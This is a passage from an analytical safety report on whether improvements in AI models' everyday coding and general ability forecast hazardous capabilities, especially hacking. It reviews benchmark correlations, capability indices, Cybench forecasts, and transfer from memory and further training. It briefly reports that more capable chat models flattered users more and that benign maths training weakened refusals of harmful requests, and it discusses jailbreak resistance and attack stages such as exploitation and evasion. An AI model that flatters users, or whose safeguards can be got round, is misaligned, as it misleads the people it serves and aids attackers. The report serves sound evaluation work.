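However, WMDP is a limited measure of danger because it tests whether a model can pick the right answer to a question about an exploit, not whether it can produce an exploit that works. Most of the 12 ordinary benchmarks also consist of short questions with a fixed answer. Some of the correlation probably comes from that shared format, because a model that has learned to handle multiple-choice tests will do better on all of them.

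The measures of propensity and safeguards in the last two rows of the table follow the general score less closely. More capable chat models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, was only weakly related to capability, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 for three kinds of attack. A model's general capability therefore predicts its knowledge of pathogens fairly well, but is a poor guide to how easily someone could use a jailbreak to extract that knowledge.

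Even with a correlation of 0.86, predicting a model's hacking-knowledge score from its general score leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{1-0.86^2}$, or about half a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, one model in twenty will score at least 0.84 standard deviations higher on hacking knowledge than its general score predicts.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The models in these two studies are now old, and so are most of the benchmarks. Researchers also rarely have scores for every model on every benchmark. Benchmarks saturate within a year or two, meaning scores get so close to the maximum that further gains no longer show, and people then stop running them on new models.

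Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with a table in which only about a fifth of the cells had an entry: 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used the same test-theory curve that describes a system attempting a single task, but with a whole benchmark in place of the task:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (no longer its compute), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale if other models link their tests. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken 2 and 3, we can use test 2 to compare the difficulty of tests 1 and 3.

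Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

A single capability score per model reproduces benchmark results fairly well. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also used this score to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon, fitting a line to about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The score explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks, so combining many tests predicted the time horizon better than most single tests did. This gives a company that tracks one success rate in one line of work a reason to track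 several.

A single index predicts some benchmark scores poorly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly to find software flaws would be such a specialist, so its index could understate its hazardous capabilities. Epoch also calculates versions of the index for separate fields, including hacking.

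Ho and colleagues also tested the method as an alarm. They simulated years of benchmark results in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and under moderate noise the method detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They suggest using it to flag possible accelerations for investigation. That false alarm rate would be tolerable if each alarm led to a day or two of checking, but hard to accept if each led to weeks of testing for hacking ability.

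### Wide ranges flatter the correlation

Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its data. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The gap is small, so a coding score predicts a maths score almost as well as it predicts another coding score.

Epoch itself cautions that some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would still show a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time by chance.

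The correlations are also bound to be high because the models span so many years. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, from 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, and models six years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only recent models is more likely to rank them differently from other tests.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose that two measures correlate at $r$ across a wide group of models, and we then look only at a narrower group, whose spread on the first measure is a fraction $u$ of the original. If the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation in the narrower group is

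$$r_u = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.86$, halving the spread reduces the correlation to 0.64. The leading models span much less than half the full range. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 are about 1.25 units apart, but the ten best models at the time of the study were within about 0.2 units of each other. That is roughly a sixth of the range, for which the formula gives a correlation of 0.27.

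This is only an illustration, since it takes a correlation from one study and a range from another, and treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one. Still, I think it explains why comparing this month's leading models shows that each has its own strengths, while plotting several years of models shows a single line. General ability is a good guide to whether a model from 2026 knows more about viruses than one from 2023, but a poor guide to which of two current rivals knows more.

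### A second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a PCA, on newer and harder benchmarks, with a smaller first component that explains about half the variance. The analysis included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and Epoch filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models. The weights on the first component were all positive and similar in size, so it was again roughly an average of the scores. If Epoch standardised the columns as in the example above, a share of one half implies an average correlation of no more than 0.5, well below the median of 0.73 from its other analysis. The choice of models and benchmarks can evidently change the result a lot.

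The second component gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent: office work in a simulated company (0.42), operating a computer through its screen (0.37 and 0.35) and building factories in a video game (0.33). It gives negative weights to understanding video (−0.35), predicting the motion of objects in pictures (−0.28) and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark (−0.26). A model scores high on this component if it is a better agent, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than its general score would suggest. The component is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude.

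Epoch compared the second component with what PCA finds in random data of the same shape and called it borderline significant. It may be partly noise, though it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents. It is also small compared with the first component. But multi-step cyberattacks and long unsupervised plans require agent skill. If a developer improves its model mainly along the second component, an average over all benchmarks will understate the change in the abilities that matter most for hacking and autonomy. A company whose customers mostly want help with maths homework could see almost none of that change.

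### Ability or size?

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) raises the more basic objection that a "general ability" extracted from models' scores could be little more than an indirect measure of their size, since bigger models do better at almost everything. *Construct validity* is a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it claims to measure.

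Kearns criticizes two methods. Social scientists had applied factor analysis, the technique behind theories of general intelligence in people, to language models. Factor analysis resembles PCA but accounts for measurement error in each test separately. According to Kearns, these studies left model size out of their statistical models, even though the dominant factor in each study rose with size. That omission would be harmless in studies of people, who have no comparable size that predicts their test scores. Ruan and colleagues accounted for scale but used PCA, which doesn't separate measurement error from ability. If a benchmark's confusing answer format lowers some models' scores, PCA treats the resulting differences as differences in ability.

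Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of reasoning problem, from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between the problem types was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each score from the number of parameters, a measure of model size, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48.

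So size accounts for part of the pattern, but a substantial correlation remains among models of similar size. The remainder could come from better training data, better methods or longer training, none of which the parameter count captures. It could also arise because many of the models on such leaderboards are slightly modified copies of one another, which means there are fewer than 4,395 independent data points.

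Kearns proposes a combined model in which size influences several abilities and each test has its own error. Without size in the model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. In the combined model, which also replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The S-shaped curves seem to explain most of this change, since a version with the curves but without size gave nearly the same split. When Kearns used the abilities to predict the top fifth of scores on a problem type not used to fit the model, the average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over Ruan and colleagues was not statistically significant.

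The dominance of one general component depends partly on the statistical model, so I wouldn't treat "80% of the variance" as a fixed property of AI systems. Whether that component is ability or size matters little when comparing different AI models, because either will predict the hazardous score, but it matters a great deal when a single deployed system improves while its parameter count stays the same.

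### Forecasting a hacking test

A pattern that fits past models well can still fail on future ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by publishing dated forecasts in February 2025, including some for a hacking benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. The researchers chose this rating over the first principal component because nearly every leading model has one. It also suits this report because votes by ordinary users on their own questions are about as close to everyday success as a public measure gets.

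They first checked several predictors on 38 existing models. They fitted a curve to the earlier models, used it to predict later models' scores on six ordinary benchmarks, and recorded the typical error.

| What the forecaster knows about a new model | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Release date | 14.6 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| First principal component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 |

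Predicting from users' votes instead of the date cut the error by almost half. But none of the six benchmarks measures a hazardous capability, and some test periods lasted only two months.

For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues had no Elo ratings for future models, so they extended the trend in the best ratings to a future date and converted the projected rating into a benchmark score. Their "low-elicitation" forecast assumed a simple scaffold, and their "high-elicitation" forecast assumed the best results that anyone would publish. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their own simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. For January 2026, the low-elicitation forecast was 54% and the high-elicitation forecast was 87%.

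The hacking benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" contests, where players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Around the time of the forecast, the best agent on Princeton HAL's leaderboard solved 25% of the tasks. Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation by January 2026. They expected the high-elicitation score to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

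Progress was faster than the low forecast. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025, four months ahead of that forecast, although the scaffold may differ from the one the forecast assumed. Anthropic reported 76.5% for the same model when it had ten attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, solved 89% of the tasks with one attempt at each, according to *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's later tests. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had both reached 100%.

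These last scores cover only the 35 of the 40 tasks that Anthropic runs. Even if Opus 4.5 had failed all five missing tasks, it would have solved 78% of the full set, well above the forecast of 66%. Under the same assumption, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have solved 87.5%, so it is unclear whether they passed 90% on all 40. If they did, it happened no later than the first month of the three-year interval.

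The forecast correctly predicted the direction of change but underestimated its speed, which is the more dangerous way to be wrong. A developer that had planned its next round of hacking tests around December 2026 would have been at least eight months late. Nearly all of Pimpale and colleagues' data came from models that improved through more pre-training, and they had warned that models trained to reason at length before answering could progress faster. Ho and colleagues similarly found that a trend in general capability drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models.

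The forecast could have failed in two ways. Elo ratings may have risen faster than the trend while hacking scores kept their old relation to them. In that case, a developer watching the ratings would have seen the acceleration and could have tested early. Or hacking scores may have risen faster than the ratings implied, for example because new training methods helped agents more than they helped chat. Then the ratings, which come from users' votes, would have given too little warning. One could find out which happened by putting the actual rating of Opus 4.5 into the 2025 curve and checking whether it predicts a score near 89%, after allowing for shifts in Elo ratings as new models join the pool.

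The exercise would be hard to repeat with Cybench for newer models. AI World reports that Anthropic, in its documentation for Opus 4.6, called the benchmark saturated and "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". Once every new model scores 100%, general ability can keep rising while the hacking score stays the same, and the correlation between them will fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

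## Does a pattern across models hold when one deployed system improves?

All these correlations come from comparing different models, but the company with the coding assistant wants to know whether an assistant that got better at coding between January and March also got better at hacking. A pattern among many individuals need not hold when one of them changes. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes than before.

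Differences in size, training data and release date affect both a model's coding ability and its hacking ability. But when one deployed assistant improves, its developer may have worked only on coding.

### Allowing for the release date

Because newer models are better at nearly everything, part of any correlation across several years comes from the release date. A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two skills, $x$ and $y$, would correlate among models with the same release date $t$:

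$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{xt}\,r_{yt}$ is the correlation that the date would produce by itself. Suppose coding and hacking scores correlate at 0.85, and each correlates with the release date at 0.9. The product is then 0.81, and subtracting it from 0.85 leaves 0.04. Dividing that by the denominator, 0.19, gives a partial correlation of about 0.21. Coding scores therefore account for 72% of the variation in hacking scores across the whole table, but about 4% among models of the same age.

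The result depends heavily on the input correlations. If each skill correlated with the date at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the partial correlation would be 0.58.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) made this correction for 19 models scored on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, short programs and graduate-level science. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark (correlations of roughly 0.69 to 0.85). After the correction, all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, at 0.71 on average. The general capability component explained 77% of the variance, compared with 90% before the correction.

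With five benchmarks, a share of 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before the correction. (Krakauer gives 0.82, but that seems to be the average for a larger set of eight benchmarks.) So the release date explained part of the pattern, but much less than in the invented example. The correction lowered some correlations more than others. The correlation between school maths and graduate-level science, for instance, fell to 0.47.

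Models of the same age still differ in size, which accounted for another part of the pattern in Kearns's data. But correcting for more of these differences would still leave us comparing different models. To draw conclusions about one system over time, we need to know why the scores are correlated, or we need to test a system before and after it improves.

### One ability or many?

Epoch AI offers a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for the general capability component. In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve a model only by raising that ability. In the contingent explanation, models have many skills that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, and developers have enough money to work on everything at once.

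AI training has produced both narrow and broad abilities. AlphaGo played go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in text from the web, and then did better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a system whose developer improves it only on benign work. Hacking improves along with coding if both depend on one ability, but if the skills are separate, hacking improves only if the coding work happens to exercise it. The same disagreement underlies a dispute over where Claude Mythos Preview got its hacking skill.

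The truth could also be a mixture. Let $x$ be everyday success, $h$ hazardous ability and $g$ general ability, and let $s_x$ and $s_h$ be the skills specific to each kind of work:

$$x = \lambda_x g + s_x, \qquad h = \lambda_h g + s_h$$

The constants $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_h$ describe how much everyday success and hazardous ability each depend on general ability, $g$. Suppose both constants equal one, and an update raises everyday success by ten points without affecting $s_h$. Hazardous ability rises by ten points if the whole gain came through $g$, by two if two points came through $g$ and eight through $s_x$, and not at all if the whole gain came through $s_x$. The correlation across models is the same in all three cases, because it depends on how models differ from each other and not on what this update changed.

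Epoch AI leans slightly towards the view that skills improve separately, partly because of the "Claudiness" component. Anthropic worked hard on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if training on one kind of work improved all the others. Neither argument is strong, because the component is barely distinguishable from noise and developers might buy specialised data even if the gains spread to other work.

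Krakauer's data are weak evidence in the same direction. On four benchmarks, the general component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models after that. We would expect this decline if developers had begun to specialise, but four models are far too few to show that they had.

The choice of tests also affects the result. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, and that the many new benchmarks of 2024 mostly tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. IQ tests are also selective, since they avoid specialised knowledge. If people took AI benchmarks and models took IQ tests, a single score would summarise the results less well. So a strong general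 component among popular benchmarks is weak evidence about an unusual skill that none of them tests.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that gave every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained a separate copy of each of 61 open models on the practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks, then tested it on that benchmark. This training raised how often two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order from about 76% to about 88%. After the training, a single component explained 86% of the variance in the models' scores.

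This suggests that the models share a general potential and that developers have prepared them to different degrees for different tasks. An earlier paper from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that new and old models follow the same scaling law after adjusting for this preparation. Some of the newer models' advantage therefore came from practising the kind of task in the test.

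The 86% probably overstates how much a single potential matters among similar models, because the largest model in the experiment had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a wide range of sizes raises correlations. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice. The distinction between potential and preparation is still useful for the coding assistant, because training on customers' tasks is largely preparation. It could make the assistant much more successful at coding without changing its potential much.

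### New checkpoints and scaffolds

A new checkpoint, a better scaffold, stored notes and further training can all improve a deployed system, but some of these gains should carry over to other tasks much more than others.

Of the changes that can improve a deployed assistant, a new checkpoint from the model's supplier is the closest to a comparison between models. If the supplier retrained the model on a broad mix of data or switched to a larger model, the assistant is in effect a different model. Correlations across models are then a reasonable guide, and the assistant's hacking ability has probably improved too. If the supplier only trained the old model further on a narrow task such as spreadsheets, most of the gain may be limited to that task. A company that rents its model often can't tell which happened, so it is safer to assume that other abilities improved too.

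A better scaffold does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Whether it helps with other tasks depends on what the scaffold does. Letting an agent run a program, read the error message and try again helps with nearly any technical job, including an attack. A tool that looks up part numbers in one company's catalogue is useful only for tasks that involve those parts.

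*Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) tested how well one part of a scaffold, its memory design, transfers to other benchmarks and models. A memory design is a set of rules for what an agent records and how it retrieves those records. The paper used an automated search to find good designs. Designs found on one benchmark often beat both no memory and the best standard design on other benchmarks, though they usually worked best on the benchmark used in the search. On a web-browsing test, designs found with one model also helped the other models. Scaffold gains therefore seem to be partly general, so a company that adds a powerful new scaffold has reason to repeat its hacking tests even if the model is the same.

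### Notes from earlier jobs

None of the 2026 transfer experiments described here, on memory or on further training, measured a hazardous capability. They show how much gains on some ordinary tasks carry over to others, which is only indirect evidence about a system's hacking or biology capabilities.

Stored notes help most when an agent meets the same tasks again. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had agents handle 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each. All three work for The Memory Company, whose memory system the agents used. After each attempt, the agent wrote itself a rule about what to do in that situation. Mistral Large's success rate across the four rounds was 1.6 times its rate without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With the same corrections, Claude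 Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

Neither model's weights changed. A bank watching its telemetry would see a dramatic improvement, but the agent had mostly learned the right procedure for requests it had already seen. That is no reason to expect it to be better at hacking. The notes did help other models, though. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points from reading Sonnet's notes on the same set of tasks, and Sonnet gained about seven from Mistral's. A company that switches to a new model can therefore carry over much of what the old one learned.

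Gains are much smaller when the notes come from different work. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on six benchmarks, each time giving it notes only from the other five. The paper compared four kinds of note, from a complete record of the agent's commands to a short general lesson that mentioned no particular files.

| Notes given to GPT-5-mini | Average success | Terminal tasks | Machine-learning research |
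|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 31.5% | 66.7% |
| Complete records of commands | 53.4% | 27.0% | 58.3% |
| General lessons | 56.0% | 36.0% | 75.0% |

General lessons raised average success by 3.7 points, and the gains were smaller for two other models. Most of the benefit came from habits such as inspecting a program's structure first and checking the result carefully. Complete records helped a little on average but lowered success on some benchmarks, apparently because the agent followed details that didn't apply. Scores for machine-learning research change in steps of one twelfth, or about 8.3 points, so the 8.3-point gain there may come from a single task.

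All six benchmarks involve programming. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks, from household tasks in a simulated home to simple science experiments in a simulated laboratory. The researchers gave the same DeepSeek model seven different memory systems and froze each system's notes after the household tasks. Average progress on the science tasks ranged from 41% to 79%, and the researchers' own system scored highest. In another of their tests, the model made 67% progress on science tasks with no memory. If the two sets of science tasks were similar in difficulty, the household notes from most of the systems made the model worse at science tasks.

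The result also depends on the pair of tasks. The choice of memory mattered much less when Zeng and colleagues moved notes from answering questions to checking factual claims, with all seven systems scoring between 56% and 62%. *LifeMem* (2026) also found that records of past customer-service work in a shop did not carry over to an airline, though more abstract skills did.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested a situation close to the one a company would face if it pooled its customers' notes. It gave an agent the notes built up for one user, then had it work for another user with very different tasks. Once the agent could update the notes, it did about as well as an agent that had started with none, so the first user's notes were of little or no benefit to the second.

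So gains from stored notes should be mostly limited to the tasks the notes cover, with a small general benefit from better working habits. The exception is notes that contain hazardous knowledge, for example because some customers use the assistant to look for security flaws. Unlike a model's weights, these notes are in plain language, so the company can search them for attack methods without running a test.

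### Training on the users' tasks

The effects of further training are harder to predict. Training Composer on the reactions of Cursor's users changes the same weights the model uses for everything else. It might teach the model general habits of reasoning, a few tricks for popular programming languages, or both. It might also make the model worse at work that those users never ask for.

Some experiments found that gains spread widely. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on maths problems raised a model's score by about eight points on MATH500, a maths benchmark, and by 24.4 points on HumanEval, which asks for short programs, although the training data contained almost no programming. An analysis of the maths answers found that the model made fewer reasoning errors and that better formatting explained little of the gain. The analysis didn't cover the programs, so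 the coding gain may come from something other than better reasoning, such as better formatting.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found less regular results. They tested two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 18 benchmarks before and after training both on the same 48,000 maths problems. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied agents that take many steps. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four simulated environments (online shopping, household tasks, laboratory experiments or a box-pushing puzzle) and tested it in the others.

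| Experiment | Training | Change on that kind of task | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where and What to Reward?* | Maths | +8 points | Coding +24 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen | Maths | +12 | Coding +3, tool use −8 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Gemma | Maths | +2 | Coding 0, tool use +9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Household tasks | +61 | Other three environments −7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Laboratory experiments | +20 | Other three environments −2 |

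(Where an experiment used several tests of one kind, the table gives the average change.)

Cheng and colleagues trained two models on identical data, yet one got worse at using tools and the other got better. Tool use matters a great deal for hacking and autonomous action, and nobody could have told from either model's maths score whether its tool use had improved. However, Gemma had already been trained as an assistant and this version of Qwen had not, so some of Qwen's changes may come from learning how to present an answer. Its score on a test of answering questions in conversation rose from 12% to 54%, probably more because it learned the expected format than because it learned to read.

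Liu and colleagues found that agents trained in one environment usually got worse in others. Across two versions of the Llama model, success fell in 16 of 18 such comparisons. Training on similar-looking tasks did not prevent the decline. The household and laboratory environments use much the same commands, but training on household tasks reduced success in the laboratory more than training on the box-pushing puzzle did.

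These losses can be reduced or avoided. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the agent's success rate at household tasks was 22% before any practice. Ordinary shopping practice lowered it to 17%, but shopping practice with irrelevant details added to what the agent saw raised it to 26%. Broad training beforehand also helped. After practice at the puzzle, the agent's success at shopping fell by more than half without such training, but by only about a tenth when earlier training had included shopping. A developer that mixes many kinds of work into each round of training should therefore see gains spread further to other tasks, and less forgetting, than these narrow experiments suggest.

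Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its maths, but logic and puzzle-solving each improved mainly with training on that same subject. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), where models learned to pick the best of several answers, training on maths helped with code, but training on code helped only a little with maths. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, suggests that maths, code and science help each other because models have already read so much about all three, and reinforcement learning mostly brings out that knowledge. If so, benign training could also bring out hazardous knowledge that a model already has.

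Cheng and colleagues propose a mechanism that would explain both the gains and the losses. They treat a model as first choosing a strategy for a problem and then carrying it out. Training makes strategies that worked more likely, and on similar problems elsewhere the model comes to prefer them too. In the simplest case, if $S$ is the set of strategies that training favours and $M$ is the set that works on the new problem, the chance of choosing a working strategy after training is

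$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability that the model gave to those strategies before training. Suppose that an assistant looking for a security flaw used to run automatic tests 40% of the time, read the code line by line 40% of the time, and compare the program with known flaws 20% of the time. Training on users' bugs favours the first two equally, so it now uses each of them half the time. If only automatic tests would find the flaw, its chance of choosing the right method has gone up from 40% to 50%. If only a comparison with known flaws would find it, the chance has dropped from 20% to zero.

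To compare real strategies, Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort the answers to 240 questions by method. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24 for the original model. But in 12.7% of its answers, it used a method that the original model had not used in any of 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those methods may have been too rare in the original model to show up in 16 attempts.

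Training can make a model succeed more often at the first attempt without enabling it to solve anything new. On the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition, training doubled Qwen's success rate with a single attempt, from 16% to 33%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 27 of them at least once and the trained model solved 25. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised success both with one attempt, from 4% to 10%, and with 1,024, from 34% to 51%. Users mostly notice whether the first attempt works. An attacker who can easily check whether a break-in succeeded may run an agent a thousand times, so success over many attempts matters more to them.

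Some developers train a model to imitate good answers instead of rewarding its own, which makes it more likely to forget other skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma on 40,000 worked maths solutions, its scores fell on all 14 benchmarks outside maths. Two scores fell to zero, so the training probably did part of its damage to the form of the model's answers. The same problem could lower a model's score on a hacking test and make the model look safer than it is.

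Two of the 18 benchmarks score whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they measure propensity and safeguards rather than capability. After its maths training, Qwen's score fell from 74% to 66% on one and from 29% to 21% on the other. Gemma's scores fell by less than two points. These results show that benign training can make a model easier to misuse even if its hazardous capabilities stay the same.

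A developer could directly measure how much an improvement spreads to hazardous capabilities by saving the January and March versions of its assistant and giving both the same hacking tasks with safeguards off. Running each version with and without its stored notes would show how much of any change came from the notes. The test would need many tasks. With 40 tasks, the number in Cybench, and a success rate of around 20%, two standard errors of the difference between versions are about 18 percentage points. Repeating the same tasks would narrow that somewhat, but a gain of two or three points, like the one that carried over from maths to coding in Qwen, would still be easy to miss.

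## Do gains in coding foretell gains in hacking?

Hacking is the dangerous capability closest to a coding assistant's everyday work. Programmers and attackers both read other people's large programs, work out what the code does with unexpected input, run commands, study the error messages and try again. So if gains on everyday tasks carry over to any dangerous capability, they should carry over to hacking.

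### Finding a flaw and using it

An attacker needs at least two abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates *vulnerability discovery* (finding weaknesses in software) from *exploit development* (using a known weakness to make the software do something its owner never authorised).

Finding vulnerabilities is close to ordinary code review. Programmers looking for bugs and attackers looking for a way in both look for cases the code's author forgot, though attackers care only about mistakes that affect security. Developing exploits is further from everyday work, because the goal is to make software misbehave in one abnormal case rather than behave well in thousands of normal ones. But an exploit is itself a program, so an attacker can run it and see at once whether it works, much as a coding agent runs its tests.

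Other parts of an attack, such as avoiding detection, have no real counterpart in a coding assistant's work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Average success on single tasks in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while success on evasion tasks went from 51% to 52%. So a newer model can improve at the parts of hacking that resemble programming while barely improving at evasion.

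AI systems reached a high level in programming and hacking contests at about the same time. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite hacking competitions, and it finished 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. That same year, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in the leading maths and programming contests.

OpenAI's coding models followed a similar pattern. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate security skills but completed none of the multi-stage attacks in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. OpenAI described the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as the most capable coding agent to date. It was also the first model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below "Critical" on its risk scale, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached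 "High".

Attackers can also use coding agents. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which novices and technically skilled people struggled with the harder hacking challenges, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND now finds that people without hacking expertise can solve all of those challenges, and that anyone who can install Claude Code has access to the necessary ability. Better models explain some of this change, and the move from chatbots to agents that can run their own commands probably explains some too. Programmers made that move at the same time for their own reasons.

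### How fast each ability grows

METR's time horizon measures coding and hacking tasks on the same scale, by how long they would take an expert. AISI applies it to a "narrow" suite of hacking tasks, in which the model analyses one self-contained system at a time. In one comparison, AISI used 70 such tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that require an expert. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the suite and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It gives models 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). AISI estimates that, within that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

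Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's main results. An earlier study by Peters (2025) used five existing benchmarks.

| Study | Ability | Tasks | Token limit | Success threshold | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
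| AISI | Hacking | Narrow suite, up to 12 hours | 2.5 million | 80% | 4.7 months, from late 2024 |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 291 | 2 million | 50% | 5.7 months, from 2024 |
| Peters | Hacking | Five benchmarks | One attempt per task | 50% | About 5 months |
| METR's results, as analysed by AISI | Software | METR's own suite | Not the same as AISI's | 80% | 4.2 months, from late 2024 |

The doubling-time estimates are too rough to show whether hacking or coding ability is growing faster. A doubling time of 4.7 months means growth of about 5.9 times a year, 4.2 months means 7.2 times, and 5.7 months means 4.3 times. But when AISI left out one model at a time, its hacking estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which includes the 4.2 for software. In November 2025, AISI had estimated 8 months for hacking, so three more months of data changed its estimate by far more than the gap between hacking and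 software.

Similar growth rates are also weak evidence that one ability predicts the other, because developers could produce them by working on each ability separately. Models that depart from the trend are more informative. If a model is far ahead of the trend in hacking, we can check whether it was also ahead in coding.

Coding gains can give early warning of hacking gains only if hacking lags behind coding. It does lag when models have a small token budget, but may not when they have a large one. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of about three hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks, while METR measured nearly five hours on software tasks for the older Opus 4.5. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens, its hacking horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate.

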